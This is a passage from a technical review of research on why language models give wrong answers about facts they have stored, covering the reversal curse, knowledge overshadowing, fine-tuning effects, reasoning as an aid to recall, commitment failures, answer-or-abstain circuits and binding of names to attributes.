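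Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, but kept the words of each name in their normal order. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because a few subjects get most of the mentions. A famous fact will appear in both orders somewhere in the training text, but a rare one may not, which could also help explain why the models in Calderon and colleagues' study recalled rare facts less well.

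Calderon and colleagues dispute the idea that models learn the link in only one direction. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the encoded facts and the reverse questions for 74%, but the difference disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. For nine of the 13 models, reversed multiple-choice questions were easier than direct ones. They infer that models store the link in both directions and fail only to recall it.

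That inference is weaker than it looks, because a multiple-choice question puts the answer in the prompt. If a model reads "Love and Money" among the options, it can recall the band's bassist, match him to the Bobby Paterson named in the question, and choose correctly. This requires only the association from band to bassist, which is the order the model learned. The results show that the weights contain the fact, but not that the model has a link from Paterson to the band.

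A fact can therefore be stored in the model and still be missing from the vector at the subject name. When the question names Paterson and the vector at his name contains nothing about Love and Money, the error is an upstream fault, even though the model can name him when asked about the band. WikiProfile compares only answers, so it can't show how many of the recall failures it finds are of this kind and how many occur later, in extraction.

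### Stronger associations that crowd out the right one

Sometimes a model could recall the right answer, but a more common fact displaces it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. When a question sets several conditions, one can dominate the others. For example, a user who asks for a female pioneer of a field whose famous pioneers are men might get the name of a famous man, because the field outweighed the word "female".

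Zhang and colleagues found that models give false answers that combine pieces of several true facts, even when everything in their training text is true. They found this effect in both pretrained and fine-tuned models of many sizes, and they trace part of it to imbalance in the training data, where one condition appears far more often than another. Hu and colleagues use the same imbalance to explain why a model asked to choose between Fermi and Einstein may pick Einstein when the question rules him out.

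A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), reports that the hallucination rate rises log-linearly with the relative popularity of the dominant knowledge, the length of the knowledge and the size of the model. Each doubling of one of these therefore adds a roughly constant amount to the rate.

The effect of model size seems to conflict with the Gemma results, where larger models recalled a greater share of what they had encoded. Both could be true, because a larger model may answer more questions correctly overall and still make more errors on questions where a popular fact competes with a rare one.

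If a model stores the right answer but produces another one, it should be possible to recover the right answer without teaching the model anything new. Zhang and colleagues tried this by changing how the software picks the next word, so that overshadowed conditions had more influence. This reduced hallucinations by 11% to 39% without further training, depending on the model and dataset. The models must already have had some of the missing information, though most of the errors remained.

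Overshadowing also affects questions without names. Hu and colleagues asked language models whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many recommended walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model.

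### What happens inside the model when recall fails

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, traced how recall failed across the layers of Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter chat model. They wrote more than 30,000 prompts that asked for the same facts in different ways, and kept the facts that the model got right with one prompt and wrong with another. When the prompt began "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", the model correctly gave mathematics. When they asked what Barrow's professional field was, it replied that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information".

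After each layer, they converted the vector at the final position into a ranking of the model's vocabulary. For each type of fact, they took whichever layer before the output most often ranked the right answer first, and then averaged these figures.

| Answer followed through the layers | Ranked first | Ranked in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, when the model gave it | 78% | 93% |
| Right answer, when the model failed | 31% | 57% |
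| Wrong answer that the model gave instead | 68% | 93% |

In most failures, the right answer never reached the top of the ranking. In successful recall, it usually emerged around layer 20 of 32 and kept its lead until the end. Under the standard translation method, wrong answers became prominent only in the last two layers, though a more sensitive method showed signs of them from the earliest layers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model guesses when the middle layers supply nothing useful. A classifier trained on how an answer's probability changed from layer to layer could tell right answers from wrong ones 88% of the time.

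In a minority of failures, the right answer became the top candidate, but later layers suppressed it. The model had retrieved the fact in those cases, so the error came afterwards, when it chose an answer.

The researchers looked only at the last position in the prompt, so the study can't show whether the fact was present at the subject name. If the right answer doesn't appear at the last position, the name's vector may have lacked it, or the attention heads may have failed to copy it. Yu and colleagues attributed most of Llama-2's errors to the second fault, a failure of extraction. But Jiang and colleagues found that MLP sublayers contributed more than attention to wrong answers, by lowering the probability of the right answer and by promoting a wrong one in the last layer.

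They also define hallucination more broadly than usual, to include uncertain and irrelevant replies. The reply about Barrow is closer to an abstention than to a false statement. In a sample of about 200 failures they sorted by hand, only a little over half named something incorrect.

### How learning new facts disrupts old ones

A model can also lose access to facts it used to recall. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. If some of those answers contain facts that were missing from its earlier training, the model may start to make mistakes about facts it used to get right.

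*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports a controlled experiment that varied the share of new facts in the fine-tuning data. Models learned the new facts much more slowly than examples that fitted what they already knew. Once they had learned new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion to the number learned.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked for the mechanism. They invented 3,000 people with names such as Darreus Hsiao and gave each a year of birth, a year of death, a university and a subject of study. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about 2,000 of these people and then fine-tuned it to answer questions. They then tested it on 1,000 people it had learned about who didn't appear in the fine-tuning data.

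The model got 54.9% of the birth years in the test right when its fine-tuning data contained only familiar people. When the birth years in that data belonged to unfamiliar people, its accuracy on birth years fell to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact fell by no more than about three percentage points.

The researchers then measured how strongly the model attended to the tokens of the person's name as it began its answer. The more new facts the fine-tuning data contained, the less the model attended to the name and the more errors it made. This fits the standard account of extraction. If the attention heads attend to the surrounding words instead of the name, the model can produce a birth year that is plausible but not based on the person named.

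To test whether the change in attention caused the errors, Dang and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers. Accuracy fell much less than without the penalty, both on questions of the same kind and on real questions based on Wikipedia. But on the Wikipedia questions, attention to names fell further, and the simplest version of their explanation doesn't predict better recall with less attention to names. They point out that training on familiar facts normally increases attention to names, and that the penalty also blocks that increase.

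They also propose a fix called KnownPatch, which puts a small number of familiar facts at the end of fine-tuning. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model fine-tuned only on familiar facts. Mixing the same examples randomly through the data worked less well. KnownPatch also helped with kinds of fact it didn't include.

This repair is some of the best evidence that models can store a fact and fail to retrieve it. The people in the test didn't appear in the added examples, so the model couldn't have relearned their details, which must have remained in the weights while it was answering incorrectly. Gottesman and Geva also restored answers lost through fine-tuning by moving a name's vector to a later layer, which supports the same conclusion.

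The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. In one comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the model on reasoning tasks about unfamiliar people, such as whether someone's birth year was odd. Performance fell by about 17% on similarly worded tasks with a different meaning, such as whether the year was even, and by less than 7% on differently worded tasks with the same meaning. Most of this work used a small model and invented biographies, but the main results also held for real facts and for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

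Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer a rival explanation, in which new names interfere with similar names the model already knows. They fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had reliably known. Its accuracy on these reached 93% while it was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when they trained it only on known facts.

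They next varied the new names. After the model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it began to make errors about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This is strong evidence that the model hadn't simply run out of capacity. It also counts against the idea that fine-tuning on unknown facts just teaches a model to make things up, since the facts about the randomly labelled places were unknown too.

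Kaplan and colleagues also trained different parts of the network separately.

| Layers trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1% | 93% |
| MLP only | 94% | 78% |
| All | 95% | 78% |

Changes to the MLP layers alone were enough to cause the full loss, so the damage doesn't require any change to the attention weights. The two explanations are still compatible, because attention also depends on its input vectors. If training alters the vectors for names, attention to those names may change too. The error would then begin in the vectors, and the weaker attention that Dang and colleagues measured would be one of its effects.

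Kaplan and colleagues propose keeping a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalising later versions for departing from its predictions. This reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. When they fine-tuned a model on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, the same method reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

### Thinking as an aid to recall

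Thinking before answering helps language models recall facts such as where a band first played. Such questions don't require several steps of logic, as mathematics does, so the improvement suggests that the intermediate text helps the model reach facts it has stored.

Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think recovered less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded, far below the rate for encoded facts. Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

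Models trained to think became more consistent when they did so, and gave the right answer in a larger share of their eight attempts. This is evidence against the explanation that thinking helps by making a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. The Gemma models, however, which were only instructed to reason step by step, became less consistent. It is harder to rule out that the models work out the answer from other facts. If a model can infer a fact from a Wikipedia passage, it may also be able to infer it by thinking, and the encoding test would count that fact as stored.

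To examine how thinking helps, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the length of the original text. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. On a set of simpler questions about people and things, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered.

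The repeated phrase contains no information about the question, so it probably helps because each additional token gives the model another pass through its layers before it has to answer. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never helped as much as real thinking.

The rest of the benefit seems to come from recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They then supplied the remaining facts in the prompt and turned thinking off. This recovered most of the improvement. The related facts may help for the same reason as the Wikipedia passages in the encoding test, which also surround the missing name with related facts.

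Models don't make full use of this ability by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and found that telling them to think step by step improved their recall, although they don't need that instruction for mathematics. Training that rewarded correct answers also helped models recall more of what they had stored.

But the model generates the related facts itself, and they may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the intermediate text. When that text contained a hallucination, the final answer was substantially more likely to be one too.

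## The view that the right answer is available but the model commits to another

A model can retrieve the right answer and still give a wrong one. In a minority of the failures that Jiang and colleagues traced through Llama-2, the right answer ranked first in a middle layer and then fell. On this view, many hallucinations happen at commitment, the point in a text where the model settles on one answer instead of giving another or abstaining. The main evidence comes from the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens at that point. If the right answer gets a substantial share of the probability, the model has apparently learned the fact and retrieved it.

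### How a right answer can lose

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, make the most direct case for this view. They point out that a model can express one answer in several ways, each of which may begin with a different token. In their example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", all of which can begin an accepted name for the building, for a total of 0.490. But the most probable single token is "Mos", presumably the start of "Moscow", at 0.312. The software in this experiment always picks the most probable token, so it begins a wrong answer even though the right one has more probability overall.

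To measure how much probability the right answer has, Yeom and colleagues add up all the tokens that can begin it:

$$P_{\text{mass}}(t;c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid Q, y_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is an answer, $S_c$ is the set of first tokens of its accepted names, $Q$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the text written before token $t$. Each set comes from the dataset's list of accepted answers, usually 5 to 20 per question, with variations in capital letters and spacing.

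Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, had described the same problem in multiple-choice tests. If a model splits its probability between "computer" and "PC", but only "computer" is among the options, a wrong option can score higher. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this can't affect the result when the total probability of everything outside the options is less than the gap between the top two options.

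The same reasoning applies to the cathedral. The probabilities of "Mos" and "Saint" differ by only 0.068, and all the other tokens have a combined probability of 0.444, so other wordings of the right answer could change the outcome. If "Mos" had a probability of 0.7 and "Saint" had 0.2, the other tokens would add up to only 0.1, too little to make up the difference of 0.5.

### How often the right answer is available

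Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions and answer questions) from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 3,000 short questions from two standard datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The researchers treated the first token of the response as the point of commitment, because these models answer short questions immediately. They counted a commitment failure when a model answered wrongly while the right answer had a probability mass of at least 0.2.

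The table shows six of the nine models. The last three columns are percentages of each model's wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | With a wrong first token | With a right first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16.5% | 2.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 31.5% | 6.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 40.7% | 6.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 15.7% | 3.3% | 12.4% |
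| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 32.6% | 8.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47.0% | 10.2% | 36.8% |

Commitment failures made up between 16% and 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size in both families. It still rose when the researchers set the threshold at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4. The number of commitment failures also rose. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, it went from 401 to 780, while other errors fell from 2,158 to 879. We would expect this if larger models more often retrieve the right answer as a candidate but don't always choose it.

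However, a probability of 0.2 is a low threshold for saying that a model knows the answer. In these models, the probability mass on the right answer roughly matched how often they answered correctly, so a mass of 0.2 suggests about a one-in-five chance of being right. If one wrong answer has the remaining 0.8, it is four times as probable as the right one, and the mistake is in the probabilities, which the earlier layers helped to produce, rather than in the final choice. The final choice is at fault only when the right answer has more total probability than any other answer and the model still doesn't choose it, as in the cathedral example.

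### Names that share a first token

In about 20% of the commitment failures, the model's first token was wrong, as when it wrote "Mos" and the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. In the other 80% or so, the first token could have begun the right answer, but the model continued with something else. For example, it might write "Adam Levine" when the right answer is Adam Smith.

The measure works badly in this second case because both names begin with "Adam". If the model gives "Adam" a probability of 0.9, the measure counts all of it towards Adam Smith, even though the model may have been about to write "Adam Levine" and may have given the economist almost no probability. Names are especially prone to this problem because many people share a first name and many place names begin with "Saint" or "New".

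The paper's own mathematics shows how serious this is. Yeom and colleagues assume that a model has a probability for each candidate answer before it picks a token, which they call its belief. They prove that

$$\left|P_{\text{mass}} - \text{belief}\right| \leq (1-\gamma) + (K-1)\,\epsilon$$

where $\gamma$ is the probability that the model starts with a listed token when it is giving the right answer, and $K$ is the number of candidates. The last term, $\epsilon$, is the highest probability that a model giving some other answer would start with one of the same tokens. The measure is accurate only if $\epsilon$ is close to zero, which Yeom and colleagues describe as the answers being well separated.

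Suppose Adam Smith and Adam Levine are the only candidates, and the model always begins either name with "Adam". Then $\gamma = 1$, $K = 2$ and $\epsilon = 1$, so the measure could be wrong by as much as 1. A model that was certain of Adam Levine would have a probability mass of 1 on Adam Smith but a belief of 0 in that answer. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for the kind of error that makes up most of the total.

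Yeom and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations and an appendix that the measure can't tell these possibilities apart, but they still include these errors in the headline range of 16% to 47%. Without those errors, the range is about 3% to 10%. This smaller share still rises steadily with model size in Llama, but in Qwen it levels off at about 6% from 4 billion parameters up.

Even the smaller figures may be too high. In the cathedral example, some of the probability on "C" could belong to the Cathedral of Christ the Saviour, which is also in Moscow. The rules for building the token sets also allow "The", which the paper lists among the most common first tokens for the two smallest Qwen models. If "The Beatles" were an accepted answer, the probability of every other answer beginning with "The" would count towards it.

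Yeom and colleagues also looked at the second token when the first was right. In the largest Llama model, the second token could also have begun an accepted answer 83% of the time, and the model was nearly certain of that token. In their example, a model writes "George Washington Carver", the agricultural scientist, when the answer is George Washington.

That example doesn't fit their scoring well. They mark a short answer wrong if it fails a text match with the accepted answers, and such tests normally accept any response that contains one of them. "George Washington Carver" contains "George Washington", so it would normally pass. Some of these errors may be correct answers in a form missing from the list of accepted answers. If the list had only "New York City" and the model answered "New York", the first two tokens would match and the model could be very confident, but a simple text match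 would mark the answer wrong.

The results for longer answers don't settle the matter, because the paper gives two incompatible accounts of them. Yeom and colleagues asked the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply in full sentences. According to the main text, the right answer had an average probability mass of 0.77 at the point of commitment in wrong responses. According to an appendix, its probability mass stayed near zero throughout the wrong responses, which would mean the model never had the right answer available.

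### Whether different wordings explain the errors

The cases with a wrong first token are the best test of whether the right answer loses because its probability is spread over several wordings. In the same Qwen model, the most probable token for the right answer averaged a probability of 0.26 in these failures, compared with 0.78 in correct answers with a mass of at least 0.2. Yeom and colleagues first present this as a difference in how the model distributes a similar amount of probability.

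But part of this result follows from how the comparison was set up, because no right token can have a probability above 0.5 when a wrong token wins. An appendix also reports that the right answer's total probability was much lower in the failures (about 0.26) than in the correct answers (about 0.79). So the right answer lost mostly because it had less probability, not because the model had divided that probability among more tokens.

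The largest instruction-tuned models hardly divide the right answer's probability among different wordings. In the typical failure of this kind, a single token held 99% of that probability in Llama 70B and nearly 100% in Qwen 72B. The wrong token was 1.45 times as probable as all the right tokens together in Llama and 1.65 times in Qwen, so adding up the different wordings would not make the right answer more probable than the wrong one.

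The researchers tested this by grouping tokens that belonged to the same answer and choosing the most probable group. This corrected 2.4% of the first-token failures in Llama 70B and 1.8% in Qwen 72B, or about four and two answers, respectively, out of the 3,000 questions each model attempted. It helped more in the base versions, where it corrected 5.7% and 6.7%. The mechanism in the cathedral example can therefore occur, but it accounts for very few of the errors that large chat models make.

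### Confident errors about facts a model knows

Yeom and colleagues build on earlier evidence that models can be confident and wrong about facts they know. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested this with Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and consistently over six attempts, then asked these again after a short introduction and looked for wrong answers.

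In one introduction, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are preparing for a test, and Alice asks the questions. The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways. The simplest was the probability of the first token of its answer. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

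Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the cutoff. Some of the same confident errors appeared with both introductions. For Llama on TriviaQA, about 27% of the questions that produced a confident error with at least one introduction did so with both, compared with about 4% expected by chance. These errors are not just random noise, but most depended on how the researchers introduced the question.

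The story about the students allows another explanation. In it, Alice is the smarter of the two and they only need to pass the test, so a wrong answer from Bob might be a plausible continuation even if the model could give the right one. The child's request doesn't have this problem, and it also produced confident errors.

Simhi and colleagues took more care than Yeom and colleagues to exclude right answers that a simple test would mark as wrong. They discarded responses that contained a synonym of the answer, shared more than half its words, or differed from it by only a few letters, which removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors. Their strict rules probably removed some genuine errors too, but a reduction this large is a reason for caution about studies that only match text against a list of accepted answers.

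In a follow-up paper, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) report that confident errors about known facts made up between 9% and 43% of cases. They also checked whether their test for knowledge was reliable. Steering can't give a model a fact that it never learned, so it should correct more errors about known facts than about unknown ones. It reduced errors about known facts by as much as 22%, and errors about unknown facts by less than 8%. This is good evidence that the models had stored the facts that the test counted as known.

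The work of Simhi and colleagues is weaker evidence that the error occurred at the last step. If a wrong first token has a probability of 0.9, all the other tokens share 0.1, which is below Yeom and colleagues' threshold of 0.2. The most confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found therefore can't be commitment failures with a wrong first token. The right answer had little probability left by the last step, which fits better with a retrieval failure triggered by the new introduction.

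### Instruction tuning and confidence

Both groups found that instruction-tuned models are more confident than base models when they are wrong. Simhi and colleagues report that about 20% of errors in the base Mistral model, with the child's introduction, had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

Yeom and colleagues found that this effect grows with size. They measured the average probability of the wrong token when the right answer had a probability mass of at least 0.2 but the first token was wrong.

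| Model family and version | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, base | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Llama, base | 0.26 | 0.33 |

These results fit the earlier evidence that GPT-4 became less calibrated after pretraining. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning concentrates probability on one answer, which makes a model more likely to give that answer whether it is right or wrong. Tests that reward guessing could encourage developers to train models this way, though neither group examined the training itself.

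But making a model more confident doesn't by itself make it wrong more often. If a base model gives one answer a probability of 0.4 and another 0.3, raising the first to 0.7 leaves the order unchanged, and software that picks the most probable token will give the same answer. In these experiments, the instruction-tuned versions of the largest models answered more questions correctly than the base versions, with 44.7% against 37.5% for Llama and 36.4% against 34.3% for Qwen. Greater confidence could cause more errors when the software draws tokens at random, because a right answer in second place would come up less often.

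Instruction tuning also doesn't explain why commitment failures become more common as models grow. In the base versions of Llama, they rose from 18% of wrong answers in the smallest model to 40% in the largest. In Qwen, the rate was 15% in the smallest base model and 42% in the 72B base model, close to the 16% and 41% in their instruction-tuned versions. The Qwen base models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters had rates of 2% or less, but they tended to begin their output with a line break, so they didn't choose an answer at the first token.

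Instruction tuning makes many wrong answers look more certain, so they are harder to catch by checking the model's confidence. But there is little sign that it makes the model choose a wrong answer over the right one more often. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Yeom and colleagues draw.

### Choosing between an answer and an abstention

A model can also make the wrong choice between answering and abstaining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this choice just before the first token of the response. They identified 17 tokens that tend to begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I", as in "I don't know". They then defined the commit-abstain margin as

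$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*(x)}(x) - z_{a^*(x)}(x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities, $a^*$ is the highest-scoring of the 17 abstention tokens, and $c^*$ is the highest-scoring of all the others. A positive margin favours an answer. For one unanswerable question, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a margin of 3.25, which made the top answering token about 26 times as probable as the top abstention token.

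This margin depends on only one token from each side, so it could be misleading for the same reason as in the cathedral example. But its sign matched whether the full response was an answer or an abstention in 97.6% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of 1,000 questions. On average, the margin favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one Qwen model to 41% in one Gemma model. But it also favoured abstention for about 29% of the answerable questions. The models therefore separated the two kinds of question imperfectly, rather than simply being too willing to answer.

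To find which parts of a model affect the choice, the researchers used the fact that each attention head and MLP sublayer adds its output to the residual stream. If they hold the final scaling step fixed, the margin is a sum of separate contributions:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k(x)$$

Here $v_k$ is the contribution of component $k$, and $\kappa$ collects the terms that don't come from any component. They gave each promising component an adjustable gate, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training under pressure to open every gate, and separately under pressure to close every gate.

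They classed a component as promoting commitment if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close it, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open it. Together, the two groups made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

The components that promote commitment tended to come earlier. In all ten models, they outnumbered the others in the first 60% of the layers. The margin towards an answer also grew through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even on unanswerable questions that the model went on to decline, where it then fell sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the margin kept growing until about 90% of the way through, and the later fall was too small to reverse it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that early layers push the model towards answering, and that later layers counteract this, but often too weakly.

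The interventions only partly support this explanation, although both changed the rate of false answers in the expected direction. Strengthening the commitment components up to three times raised false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 41.8%. Strengthening the abstention components by the same amount lowered false answers to 19.7%, but the models also wrongly declined more of the answerable questions.

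Removing the commitment components made the models switch from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. If these components mainly pushed a model to answer, removing them should have had the opposite effect. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that they also help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the margin did separate the two much less well without them.

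The labels can be misleading. In an example from the paper, a component adds about 0.3 to the margin in favour of answering on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The method classes this component as promoting abstention, even though it pushes the model towards an answer in both cases, and most strongly when the model should abstain. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a small set of components influences the choice, but weaker evidence that early components simply favour answering and late ones abstention.

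They also show that a model can contain more information about whether a question is answerable than it uses. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of these components. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone. It also reduced the share of answerable questions wrongly declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. Even a linear classifier achieved most of the gain in accuracy.

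None of the three benchmarks was designed to test how a model handles names it doesn't know. One contains questions with no established answer, such as those about unsolved problems and future events. Another contains questions about things a given passage doesn't mention, and the third removes a document the model needs to complete a chain of reasoning. One supposedly unanswerable question is whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, which a model could discuss usefully without inventing anything.

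Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their explanation doesn't cover a model that names the wrong cathedral. It could apply to an invented athlete such as Michael Batkin, but the mechanism may differ. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines such questions by default unless features for known names override that default, whereas the models Nguyen and colleagues studied began with a bias toward answering. Running the gating experiment on questions about real and invented people would show whether the same components control both decisions.

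## The view that errors come from load

On the load view, many false answers arise because the model has too much to handle at once. For example, a model may correctly report where Bob lives when the prompt mentions only Bob, but give Alice's city when the prompt mentions twenty people.

A higher error rate on harder questions doesn't by itself show that load causes the errors. Researchers also have to confirm that the model has stored the fact, since a harder question may otherwise only reveal that the fact is missing. To locate the error, they have to check the vector at the name, since load could cause either an upstream or a downstream fault.

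### How models match names with attributes

When a prompt describes several people, the model must track which details belong to whom, a task called binding. The details come from the prompt, so the model has to hold them in its internal vectors instead of retrieving them from its weights.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that the larger LLaMA and Pythia models attach matching labels to a name and its attribute. Each label is a pair of vectors, which the model adds to its representations of the two:

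$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad\quad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E(e)$ represents the name $e$, $f_A(a)$ represents the attribute $a$, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the two halves of label $k$. To answer a question about a name, the model looks for the attribute with the same label.

Suppose that, in a prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob in the capital of Thailand and Carol in the capital of Peru. A researcher then swaps the labels on France and Thailand.

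| Person | Label on the person | Country | Label on the country before | Label on the country after | City the model gives for the person after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | France | 1 | 2 | Bangkok |
| Bob | 2 | Thailand | 2 | 1 | Paris |
| Carol | 3 | Peru | 3 | 3 | Lima |

When asked about Alice, the model now retrieves the country with label 1, Thailand, and answers "Bangkok". The only error is in how it pairs people with countries. It still recalls the right capital for each country, and Carol's answer doesn't change.

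Feng and Steinhardt made this exchange with two people in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The rate at which the model chose the right city fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Exchanging the labels on the people instead had the same effect, and exchanging both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

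The labels also have to be different enough for the model to tell them apart. When the researchers replaced the labels with vectors that were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between two people. Crowding could cause errors this way if labels become more alike as a prompt adds names, but these experiments used only two or three people.

### Competing names in the prompt

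In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists, of up to 20 statements such as "Ann loves ale" and "Joe loves jam", on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They copied the vector at the end of one prompt into another, and arranged the two lists so that each way of finding the answer would produce a different answer.

The models combined three methods. When asked where Carol lives, a model can use the position of her statement in the list, such as third, or look for the city attached to the word "Carol". The second method doesn't work for "Who lives in Lima?", because attention only passes information forwards and "Carol" comes before "Lima". Instead, the model stores a pointer to "Carol" at the word "Lima" as it reads the list, and follows that pointer when it answers.

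Position worked well at the start and end of a list but became blurred in the middle. With 20 statements, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers in the middle positions, and many of the others came from nearby statements. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the process as a score for each statement $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

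The first term is a bell curve centred on the position $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ is greatest near the middle of the list. The other two terms add points only to the statements that the name ($i_L$) and the pointer ($i_R$) pick out. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to Gemma's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every statement as equally likely.

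In an ordinary question, all three methods point to the same statement. If the bell curve gives the right city 3.0 points and its neighbour 2.8, position alone makes the right city only about 1.2 times as likely as the neighbour. If the name adds 4 points to the right city, it becomes about 67 times as likely. A swap with a neighbour is therefore likely only when the sharper signals fail. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the words those signals referred to, the model fell back on the blurred position.

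They also padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the list of 20. The results still depended mainly on the number of statements, so the blurring comes more from competition than from length. But their experiments measure the effects of interventions and don't give ordinary error rates for each length of list. In one set of tests, Gemma 2 2B answered 98% of the questions correctly before they intervened, so the other two methods can make up for much of the blurring.

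*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) compares light and heavy load better, because it kept the facts the same and changed only the sentence structure. Its prompts included "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a statement such as "Bob is the one who prepares", which required it to connect both people with the single word "food" and keep their roles apart.

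Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. When each fact had its own sentence, most models were nearly perfect. They also improved when the shared word came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", because this order lets a model store each role at a different name. All the models had to answer with the next token, so the test doesn't show how they would do if they could reason before answering.

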